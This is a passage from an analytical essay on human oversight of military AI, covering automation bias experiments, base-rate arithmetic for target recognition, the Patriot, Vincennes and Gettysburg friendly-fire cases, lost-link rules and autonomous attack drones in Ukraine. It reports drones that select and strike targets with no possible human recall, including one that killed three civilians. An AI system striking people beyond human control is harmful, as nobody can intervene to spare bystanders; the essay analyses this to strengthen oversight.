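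A better summary would show the evidence against its conclusion on the first screen and would separate "looked and found nobody" from "could not look". Some evidence supports showing the quality of sources. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that used green, yellow and red to mark how reliable each kind of information was. People under heavy demands lost less accuracy with the colours than without them.

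The age of a report is harder to handle. The summary above goes wrong partly because it leaves the age out, yet RoboLeader's users did worse when they could see it. A display could estimate the current distance for the captain, replacing "sighted one minute ago" with "eleven people, now probably within 130 metres of the truck". But the software would have to assume a speed, and if the families have started to run, at 3 metres a second, they are already within 20 metres of the truck.

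## Matching reliance to the machine's reliability

Once the software's label appears, the captain has to decide how far to rely on it. Calibrated reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. To do that, the captain needs to know roughly how often the software makes mistakes and in what conditions.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

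Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and trustworthiness is a property of the machine. *From Reliability to Fit* describes trustworthiness as the properties that lead people to trust something. Defining it by performance is safer, because a confident tone or a polished screen can also lead people to trust a machine.

Trust in a machine and reliance on it can differ. A captain who distrusts the vehicle's software may still accept its label because there is no time for an alternative. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, found a similar gap at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Officers read about an AI system used for either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and rated their trust in it and their support for it. Compared with a baseline group, trust was 18.8 per cent lower for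 strategic use under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower for strategic use under human oversight. For battlefield use under machine oversight, officers supported the system more than they trusted it. A staff therefore cannot use a survey of its officers' trust to tell which of them will accept a system's output.

Reliance has four possible outcomes:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
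|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) sorts decisions in this way, but calls over-reliance "automation bias" and under-reliance "algorithm aversion". These names can be unfair to the person. A captain who accepts a wrong label with no sign that it is wrong has made a mistake, but has not ignored any evidence. One decision also reveals little about how well a person matches reliance to reliability, because someone who accepts advice that is right nine times in ten will sometimes accept bad advice and may still be relying on it sensibly.

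Relying too little on a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

The table works for labels, which somebody can eventually check, but less well for plans. *From Reliability to Fit* points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful one may rest on a spurious correlation. A staff can check parts of a plan, such as its travel times, but often cannot tell afterwards whether accepting the whole plan was over-reliance.

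### What "95 per cent accurate" hides

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass the drones' cameras over several days and 40 of them are hostile. The recognition software finds 95 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 38 | 48 | 86 |
| No alarm | 2 | 912 | 914 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. But only 38 of its 86 alarms, or 44 per cent, are correct. Harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones by 24 to 1, so mistaking even a small percentage of them for hostile produces more false alarms than correct ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that never raised an alarm would score 96 per cent.

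The same result follows from odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a vehicle is hostile are 1 to 24. A hostile vehicle is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to set off an alarm, so after an alarm the odds are

$$\frac{1}{24}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\frac{19}{24}$$

Suppose a captain uses software to detect hostile vehicles on a road where 40 of every 1,000 vehicles are hostile. If the software raises 38 correct alarms and 48 false ones, 44 per cent of its alarms are right. On a road where 400 of every 1,000 vehicles are hostile, the same software would raise 380 correct alarms and 30 false ones, and 93 per cent of its alarms would be right. The captain should therefore rely on its alarms more on the second road, even though the software is the same.

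This also affects the 70 per cent on the captain's screen. A confidence score is calibrated if labels with a score of 70 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the maker calibrated the score on test images in which half the vehicles were hostile. A score of 70 per cent then means that the image shifts the odds from even to 7 to 3. On a road where the odds start at 1 to 24, the same image shifts them only to 7 to 72, a probability of about 9 per cent. The captain may have good reason to start with higher odds, because a truck that stops at a defended bridge is more likely to be hostile than a random vehicle on the road. But the software's score does not account for this unless somebody built it in.

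Conditions matter as much as the mix of traffic. Jules Hurst, writing for the Modern War Institute, warns that recognition software loses accuracy whenever conditions differ from those of its training, and that its users need to know its approximate accuracy in each situation. Suppose that in dust the software finds only 80 per cent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the others. It would then raise 32 correct alarms and 144 false ones, so only 18 per cent would be right. A useful briefing for the captain would be:

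If 1 vehicle in 25 is hostile, about 44 of every 100 alarms are right in clear air, and the software misses 1 hostile vehicle in 20. In dust, about 18 of every 100 alarms are right, and the software misses 1 hostile vehicle in 5.

An alarm that is right 44 per cent of the time is far too weak to justify a shot, but it is a good reason to send a second drone. If that drone's evidence were independent and equally good, a second alarm would raise the odds to 361 to 24, or 94 per cent. The two drones that reported the truck were not independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

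### Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each had ten test rounds, in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI or a human analyst, described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

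With AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

Switching answers is not necessarily a mistake, however, since people who are unsure of their answers do well to follow good advice. Among people who had scored poorly in practice, those with little AI background corrected an error in about half of their switches and introduced one in the rest. For those with the most AI background, nearly 70 per cent of switches were corrections.

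In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials with wrong advice, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

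The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, which may have helped. Perhaps the cadets also tried harder, since they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the comparison group, who would have scored about 50 by guessing. The cadets answered in 2025 and the comparison group in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

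Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people are more inclined to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. That figure is doubtful. The paper says the analysis was limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so 236 cadets would have received about 519 pieces of advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, where keeping that answer meant agreeing with the AI. If so, the reported rates of accepting wrong advice are too low, because a cadet whose wrong answer matched the advice had nothing to switch to.

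The evidence from serving officers concerns their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a second survey, from October 2023, in which war college officers rated nine hypothetical AI systems with randomly varied features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. Average trust was 0.68 when people and software shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust But Verify*, nearly 100 officers gave usable answers. Nearly 500 officer cadets at civilian universities later took the same survey and accepted less accurate systems more readily, especially when the systems contributed most to the mission.

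The officers' trust ratings apparently reflected whether they found a system acceptable as well as whether they expected it to work. Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, when a system caused the most civilian deaths, and this effect was nearly three times as large as the effect of precision.

One officer wanted precision "above 95 percent accuracy" from any strike system without a human to hold accountable. The recogniser in the example is 95 per cent accurate, yet most of its alarms are false. For 95 per cent of its alarms to be right, it could raise only 2 false ones per 1,000 vehicles instead of the current 48. The survey did not measure how many officers would notice the difference between overall accuracy and the share of alarms that are right, because none of them had to act on an alarm. Kahn and colleagues describe their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation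 bias in a military population, and call for tests on sergeants and mid-career officers.

### When a better machine is more dangerous

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, and *From Reliability to Fit* applies their argument to command. Supervisors stay alert when a machine fails often, but when it almost never fails, they see hundreds of correct outputs in a row and gradually stop checking. The machine may also work too fast for anyone to follow, and the supervisors' skills fade from lack of use.

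Some evidence supports this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research that found people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. However, this finding compares steady aids with unsteady ones, so it does not establish what happens when a steady aid improves.

The obvious reply is that a better machine gives people fewer errors to miss. Which effect wins depends on the numbers. If a machine makes errors at a rate $e$ and its supervisor catches a share $c$ of them, the number that gets through in 1,000 decisions is $1{,}000 \times e(1-c)$. With invented catch rates:

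| Machine | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Good | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Very good | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The good machine is worse than the poor one, as Zerilli and colleagues warn, but the very good machine is the safest, even though its errors are four times as likely to get through as the poor machine's. Any machine that makes fewer than 20 errors per 1,000 decisions is safer than the poor one even if nobody checks it. Zerilli and colleagues accept this. They think complacency stops mattering once a machine is nearly perfect and clearly better than a human expert, so the danger lies with machines less reliable than that.

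The table understates the mistakes made with the less reliable machine because it omits correct advice that people reject. If the machine's alert supervisor wrongly overrules just 5 per cent of its 900 correct outputs, that adds 45 mistakes to the 20 that get through.

The comparison also makes the very good machine look better than it may be in practice, because it assumes that every machine makes the same number of decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps with the Maven targeting system needed 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. With that much labour saved, an army may well choose to make more decisions. If it makes three times as many with the very good machine, 24 errors get through, more than with the poor machine at the original number of decisions. The very good machine's rare errors may also be worse than average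 if they occur in unusual, untested situations. And an enemy will look for ways to fool the software. Once it finds one, the error rate from testing no longer applies.

This is a reason to find out where a machine falls in the table for each function, not a reason to buy a bad machine. Zerilli and colleagues recommend dividing a decision so that software handles only the parts it does almost perfectly and people have real work to do on the rest. At the bridge, the software could keep the drones from colliding without anyone watching, while the captain and the sergeant concentrate on labels in dust.

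### Comparing the remedies

Kahn and colleagues favour training as the remedy, and their cadets' results fit this, but they did not assign cadets to trained and untrained groups. Older research found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove it. Training on a system's known failures might do better because it teaches people when to be suspicious. The captain, for example, could spend an hour studying pictures of trucks that the software had mislabelled in dust. A fair test would give this training to a randomly chosen half of a group of officers, then count how many wrong labels each half accepted.

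Calibrated confidence displays have a mixed record, as the experiments on transparency showed. In the aircraft tests, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6), while the comparison group hardly responded to the description. The cadets behaved sensibly given what they had read, but the researchers had set the quality of the advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no better than the other. People who heed statements about reliability can also be misled by false ones, such as a confidence score calibrated on the wrong road.

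Making people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's is a plausible safeguard. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which the most effective designs prompted people to question the software's output and verify it independently. The aircraft experiments cannot measure the benefit, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. Some still gave up correct answers, so the safeguard is incomplete. It also takes time: the captain could look at a picture of the truck for five seconds before the label appears, but that is an eighth of the 40-second window, and jamming may already have used up much of the rest. The method suits labels that arrive well before any proposal to fire.

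Holding supervisors accountable may also help. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Trainers can also plant errors in the machine's output to keep supervisors looking for them. This counters complacency by making a reliable machine seem less reliable, but it belongs in exercises, because a planted "hostile" label during a real operation could get someone killed.

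### Checking the data before a mission

Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, propose checking the data readiness of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones. Air forces already report whether an aircraft has fuel, parts and a trained crew, and this check would tell commanders whether its data is ready too. They give the example of an aircraft that uses AI to detect and jam enemy signals, which could be mechanically sound and still fail because the enemy recently changed its signals.

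A commander would rate seven criteria as high, medium or low risk:

| Criterion | What earns the lowest risk rating |
|---|---|
| Security | Encryption that should withstand future quantum computers |
| Trust | Labels that record the data's origin and history |
| Architecture | Data stored to a common standard in the Air Force's battle management network |
| Understanding | Electronic warfare experts close to the aircraft, who can update it when the enemy tries to deceive it |
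| Accessibility | Access for every level of command and everyone else involved |
| Visibility | A brain-computer interface between operator and aircraft |
| Interoperability | Data standards shared with other services and allies |

The check is needed because a test report describes how a machine performed on last year's data, and those results may no longer apply. Hayhurst and colleagues note that the US Army rated the readiness of its Patriot air defence units by equipment maintenance and replacement, even after the system had shot down friendly aircraft.

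But none of the seven criteria measures how often the machine is right. The recogniser in the example could earn the lowest risk rating on all seven while 56 per cent of its alarms were false. "Trust" here refers to the labelling of data, and well-labelled data can still be out of date. The visibility criterion depends on technology still being researched, so no aircraft could yet earn its best rating. Hayhurst and colleagues give no rule for combining the ratings and report no trial.

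The check would be more useful with an eighth criterion, the machine's measured error rates on recent data from the place where it will operate. For the captain's drones, a technician could run the software that morning on 200 pictures of local vehicles whose owners are known. If about 1 in 25 were hostile, the sample would include only eight hostile vehicles, too few for a good estimate of how often the software misses them. The other 192 would be enough to show if the false alarm rate was 15 per cent instead of the 5 per cent the maker had promised.

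### Losing the skill to disagree

A person can reject a wrong label only if they can judge the vehicle without it. In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice round right later switched to AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 per cent. Being good at the task seems to protect people from deferring too easily, though the experiment did not assign skill levels, so the link may not be causal.

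Automation takes away the practice that operators need to maintain their skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an experienced operator may become inexperienced after years of monitoring an automated process. *From Reliability to Fit* warns that thinking skills may decay in the same way and become too hard to regain when a commander needs them. It cites as evidence a study of people who wrote essays with an AI assistant, a task quite different from commanding troops.

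Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, are more worried about officers who never acquire the skill. They use the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop it by making judgements and living with the results, so a lieutenant who has always had a recommendation on the screen may reach high command without it. The argument is plausible but rests on theory, as no study discussed here has followed officers for several years to see whether their judgement weakens.

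If it does weaken, test results for the machine alone will not show the decline. Suppose the good machine in the earlier table keeps making 50 errors per 1,000 decisions, but over five years its supervisors go from catching half of them to catching a quarter. The number of uncaught errors rises from 25 to about 38, although the software has not changed.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that military academies have officers write out the reasoning behind their decisions, argue against one another's plans and keep manual methods ready for when the software fails. These measures take time, so a force has to choose which skills to maintain. It can probably let its officers forget how to calculate fuel by hand if a second program can check the figure. The captain's unit needs to remember how to identify a truck through binoculars, because a jammer can cut off the drones and their labels together.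 Switching off the labels in one exercise in five would give soldiers some practice and show their commander how well they manage without them.

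## Intervening when the machine errs or the link fails

A captain who can recognise a truck without the software still needs enough time to overrule it. The intervention window is the time between a machine's warning or proposal and the last moment a person can change the outcome. At the bridge, this window is 40 seconds.

### A time budget for one decision

The captain has to complete four steps in that window. With invented but plausible times, the budget looks like this:

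| Step | What the captain does | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Looks up from the convoy radio and finds the alert | 6 | 6 |
| Understand | Works out what the vehicle is aiming at and who is nearby | 14 | 20 |
| Decide | Judges whether the truck is hostile and whether to fire | 10 | 30 |
| Transmit | Sends the answer to the vehicle | 2 | 32 |

That leaves 8 seconds to spare. If jamming adds 15 seconds, the total is 47 and the answer arrives too late. The total also varies. If it is normally distributed with a mean of 32 seconds and a standard deviation of 8, about one answer in six misses the deadline even without jamming.

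Now suppose the second ground vehicle sends its own alert at the same moment. The captain finishes with the first alert at 30 seconds, because the transmission needs no attention, and spends another 30 on the second. That answer arrives at 62 seconds, which is 22 too late. With a window of $T$ seconds, the number of simultaneous alerts the captain can answer is the largest whole number $n$ for which

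$$30n + 2 \le T$$

In a 40-second window, the captain can handle one alert. If the second alert had come 22 seconds after the first, its window would have stayed open until 62 seconds, and the captain would have had just enough time to handle both. The spacing of alerts therefore matters as well as their number, and a single truck can easily trigger alerts from several machines at once.

One remedy is to send fewer alerts. If both vehicles are aiming at the same truck, the software can send one question instead of two, and the answer arrives at 32 seconds. This works only if the software correctly identifies the two targets as the same truck.

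A longer window would also help, but the vehicle would have to make its proposal 22 seconds earlier to leave time for two answers. A truck approaching at 10 metres a second would then be 220 metres farther away, where the cameras capture less detail and the software makes more mistakes. Alternatively, the sergeant could take the second alert, if authorised to approve fire.

If the vehicles hold fire by default, a captain who answers late loses a shot instead of firing a wrong one. Even if they fire by default, a "wait" button would help a great deal, because the captain can press it before understanding the situation. If noticing each alert takes 6 seconds and the order takes 2 to arrive, then in 40 seconds the captain could stop six vehicles but properly approve only one shot. Against an incoming missile, however, waiting may be fatal, so the commander may have to delegate the decision to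 the machine, within limits set in advance.

### Patriot: a minute to decide and little to check

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, gave its crews a similar amount of time to intervene during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. They had about one minute to decide. They checked the aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio query for friendly aircraft to answer with a code. No reply came, so they fired.

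The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircraft's crew did not know. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover the many types in the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and that definition also fit a jet descending to land.

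The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also found that they had followed procedure. The crew had a minute to decide, nearly twice the captain's 32 seconds, but very little evidence that could have changed their minds.

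Eleven days later, a battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also designated the jet a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake. Here the crews did consult each other, but this only strengthened the error. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The centre ordered two missiles fired, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Central Command's summary does not explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile.

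The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance and described its operating protocol as "largely automatic". That protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days in Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 units watching, possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million sightings could be expected to make more than one such mistake.

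None of the nine missiles caused damage, and the board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The automation contributed to the deaths of the three aviators, but it also protected the troops, so removing it would have been dangerous too.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and providing safe return corridors for aircraft. The head of Britain's Strike Command called for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out its inquiry's recommendations. The British changes deal most directly with the missing evidence. Giving the Patriot crew more control would have helped much less without the codes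 and the communications equipment.

### Vincennes: good data, misread

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes had evidence that should have made them hesitate before shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate sensor data. The report does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so people had to make that judgement.

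Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, but he was also fighting Iranian gunboats and effectively had less than a minute to decide.

Early on, an operator picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and reported an F-14, but the airliner was not sending that code. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had aimed the IFF query at the airport and the query did not follow the airliner. Another sailor then reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing.

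The officer advising Rogers passed on the report of falling altitude without checking it, although the console in front of him showed the same altitude data. A navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure they know what is happening misperceive data that does not fit. The officer had time to glance at his console, since 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of falling altitude and the decision to fire.

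General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter, because a climbing aircraft could also have attacked at that height and range. The error was harder to catch because the large screens Rogers watched could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on those screens and separating crucial data from the rest.

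The Patriot and Vincennes crews both needed a quick way to check what they believed against independent evidence. A navy that studied only one of these cases might teach its crews to doubt their machines, after Patriot, or each other, after Vincennes. The captain at the bridge could check against a second camera's view of the road, shown beside the button that approves the shot.

### Handing control to someone who has not been following

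In December 2024 the crew of another US cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, made a similar mistake. They shot down an F/A-18 from their own carrier group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The jet's crew ejected and survived. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the ship's combat information centre had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

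Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. The new watch could therefore have learned of the fault from one line in a handover note. Word of the mistake also spread while the ship could still fire. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a legal officer elsewhere in the group who saw friendly tracks on a supposed missile, and a voice on the radio calling "Stop shooting at us". The navy later judged the captain's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*.

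A machine that passes control to a person can leave out the same kind of fact, and there is often less time for the handover than when a ship's watch changes. Software tends to hand over control when the situation has become too difficult for it, which is also when a person needs longest to understand it. If the captain has been on the radio to the convoy for ten minutes and needs 34 seconds to understand the scene instead of 14, the total rises to 52 seconds and the handover fails even on a clear link.

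The vehicle should therefore make itself safe before it hands over. It could stop, hold its fire and then send a short note such as this:

> Vehicle 2 has stopped and will not fire. Its camera has been covered in dust since 15:58. The truck at the north end has not been identified. Your permission to return fire ends at 16:10.

The note gives the vehicle's state and fault first, because the captain cannot guess them from the map. The vehicle should also keep steering and avoiding obstacles until the captain confirms taking over, so that one of them is always in control. Stopping is a poor option for a drone in fast flight or a gun facing a missile. Those machines need a person who is already following events, or permission to finish the task alone.

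### What to do when the link is lost

If the link fails completely, the machine cannot hand control to anyone. Somebody has to decide beforehand what it will do.

| Behaviour | Military cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | Low, since jamming gains the enemy little | The machine acts on old information and nobody can recall it |
| Hold position | The task stops and a drone drains its battery | The enemy can hit or capture a stationary machine, or it may block a road |
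| Return | The commander loses the machine each time the enemy jams it | The route home may reveal the unit's position, or friendly troops may fire at it |
| Disarm | No fire when soldiers may need it most | The machine cannot protect itself or the people relying on it |

A machine can combine these. At the bridge, the drones could continue searching for ten minutes, store their pictures and return. The ground vehicles could hold position and disarm, except in the narrow case where the captain has authorised return fire. A vehicle on the bridge should first drive off it, because the convoy has to cross. An enemy who discovers any fixed rule can exploit it, for example by jamming the drones every evening to make them leave.

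The rule also has to specify how long a link must be silent before it counts as lost. If three seconds is enough, short bursts of jamming will keep stopping the vehicles. If the limit is a minute, a vehicle may act for that whole minute on a permission the captain is trying to withdraw.

Continuing an attack becomes more dangerous the longer the machine operates on its own. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second covers 6 metres in the last five seconds of a drone's dive and 720 metres in ten minutes. An operator who checked the area just before the dive still knows roughly who is there, but a check made ten minutes earlier is almost useless. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who worries that if a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own, an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

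When the link returns, the captain again takes over without having followed what the machine did. The machine should report its actions during the outage, and it should not resume an attack that the captain approved before the link failed.

### Attacks without a link in Ukraine

Heavy jamming in Ukraine has led both sides to build drones that can continue without a link to their operators. Reporters and officials have documented some uses much better than others.

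The evidence is strongest for drones that finish an attack a person has started. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes "target lock" in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays an August 2026 report by Business Insider. The operator marks a target on the drone's video, and the software tracks it. If jamming cuts the video or the control link, the drone flies on and hits the target. Zhluktenko says operators often lose the signal before impact.

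This greatly reduces the effect of jamming. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that automatic guidance in the final stretch raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One or two drones could often do the work of eight or nine. CSIS drew on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, who have some interest in reporting good results, but exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

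Ukraine's defence ministry has also tested such systems, as *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts. This standard is lenient, because a drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing. The announced criteria did not include refusing to attack a wrong target.

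The evidence is less clear for drones that find their own targets. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays an analyst's statement to the BBC that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto Russian military targets they find. Zhluktenko, however, describes the Hornet as linked to its operator by satellite, and says that all deployed systems keep a person in the loop to a significant degree. Both accounts could be true if an operator confirms the target whenever the link works. How often operators do this is not public.

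*Lūžio taškas karyboje* (Lrytas, 2026), which draws on New Scientist, reports drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovsky's account of an earlier test with no link. He said that a Ukrainian unit sent quadcopters three to five kilometres, about ten minutes' flight, and let them attack whatever their AI found. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. This is weak evidence, because Kokhanovsky was not there and nobody recorded the attacks. *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* (24 Канал) reports that Ukraine did not repeat the test because its rules effectively require a person to make the final decision to strike.

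In the best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target, a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was fully autonomous. The drones that struck the city had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator's signal. This drone was in a group of about six that transmitted nothing. Investigators could read stored images of the terrain and code that showed which objects the software looked for.

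Operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it apparently chose its exact target, probably propane tanks. It then hit a wall and exploded, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. A CSIS researcher quoted there calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody could steer or recall these drones. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but not the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The account of how the software selected its target rests on the Ukrainian examination. People chose the petrol station, so even this drone did not select its target entirely on its own. But after launch, nobody could intervene to spare a person who walked into its path.

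Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that choose their own targets, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. By late August nobody had reported deaths from those tests. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that these long-range Russian drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures, which reduces their dependence on satellites. Jamming satellite signals is therefore becoming a less reliable defence, even against drones whose targets people choose.

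### Is the human delay worth its cost?

Annett and Giordano argued that human delay is worth accepting. They cited no experiment, but the Tornado inquiry offers some support, since a slower crew would probably have seen the system correct itself. In November 2025 they added that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace. Like White, they worry that machines on opposing sides could escalate against each other.

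Their own later work contains the main argument against delay. In the essay that Chauhan posted in October 2026, they describe "cognitive compression", in which the time between sensing and acting shrinks until a person can hardly intervene. They write that decisions in heavily contested conditions often have to come within seconds or fractions of a second, and that an enemy using AI may set a pace that purely human-directed forces cannot match. If so, a force that waits for its commanders to respond may lose before they do.

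Whether to wait depends on what waiting achieves. Let $e_0$ be the chance that an immediate shot would hit something harmless, and $e_1$ the chance after a delay. Let $q$ be the chance that the delay lets an attack succeed. As before, $c_f$ is the harm of a wrong shot and $c_h$ the harm of a successful attack. Waiting does less expected harm when

$$(e_0 - e_1)\,c_f > q\,c_h$$

Suppose that waiting for a second drone's view of the truck cuts the chance of a wrong shot from 30 to 10 per cent but adds a 5 per cent chance that an attacker gets through. The captain should wait unless letting an attacker through is more than four times as bad as shooting at a harmless truck. Now suppose that a radar contact has a 98 per cent chance of being a missile and a 2 per cent chance of being a friendly aircraft. If waiting would settle which it is, but a missile would then be certain to hit, the captain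 should wait only if a wrong shot is more than 49 times as bad as the hit.

Both arguments can therefore be right about different decisions. Patriot faced ballistic missiles and returning jets in the same month with the same settings. But the formula covers only one shot and leaves out the escalation that worries Annett and Giordano. A pause also gives two governments time to discover that the first shot was a mistake, though a force that pauses when its opponent does not takes the greater risk.

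Much of the autonomy used in Ukraine addresses lost links rather than slow human decisions. An operator using target lock has had time to decide but cannot keep the link open until impact. Deciding faster would not help, but letting the drone finish the attack does, and the operator still chooses the target. A jammed drone therefore does not by itself show that people are too slow.

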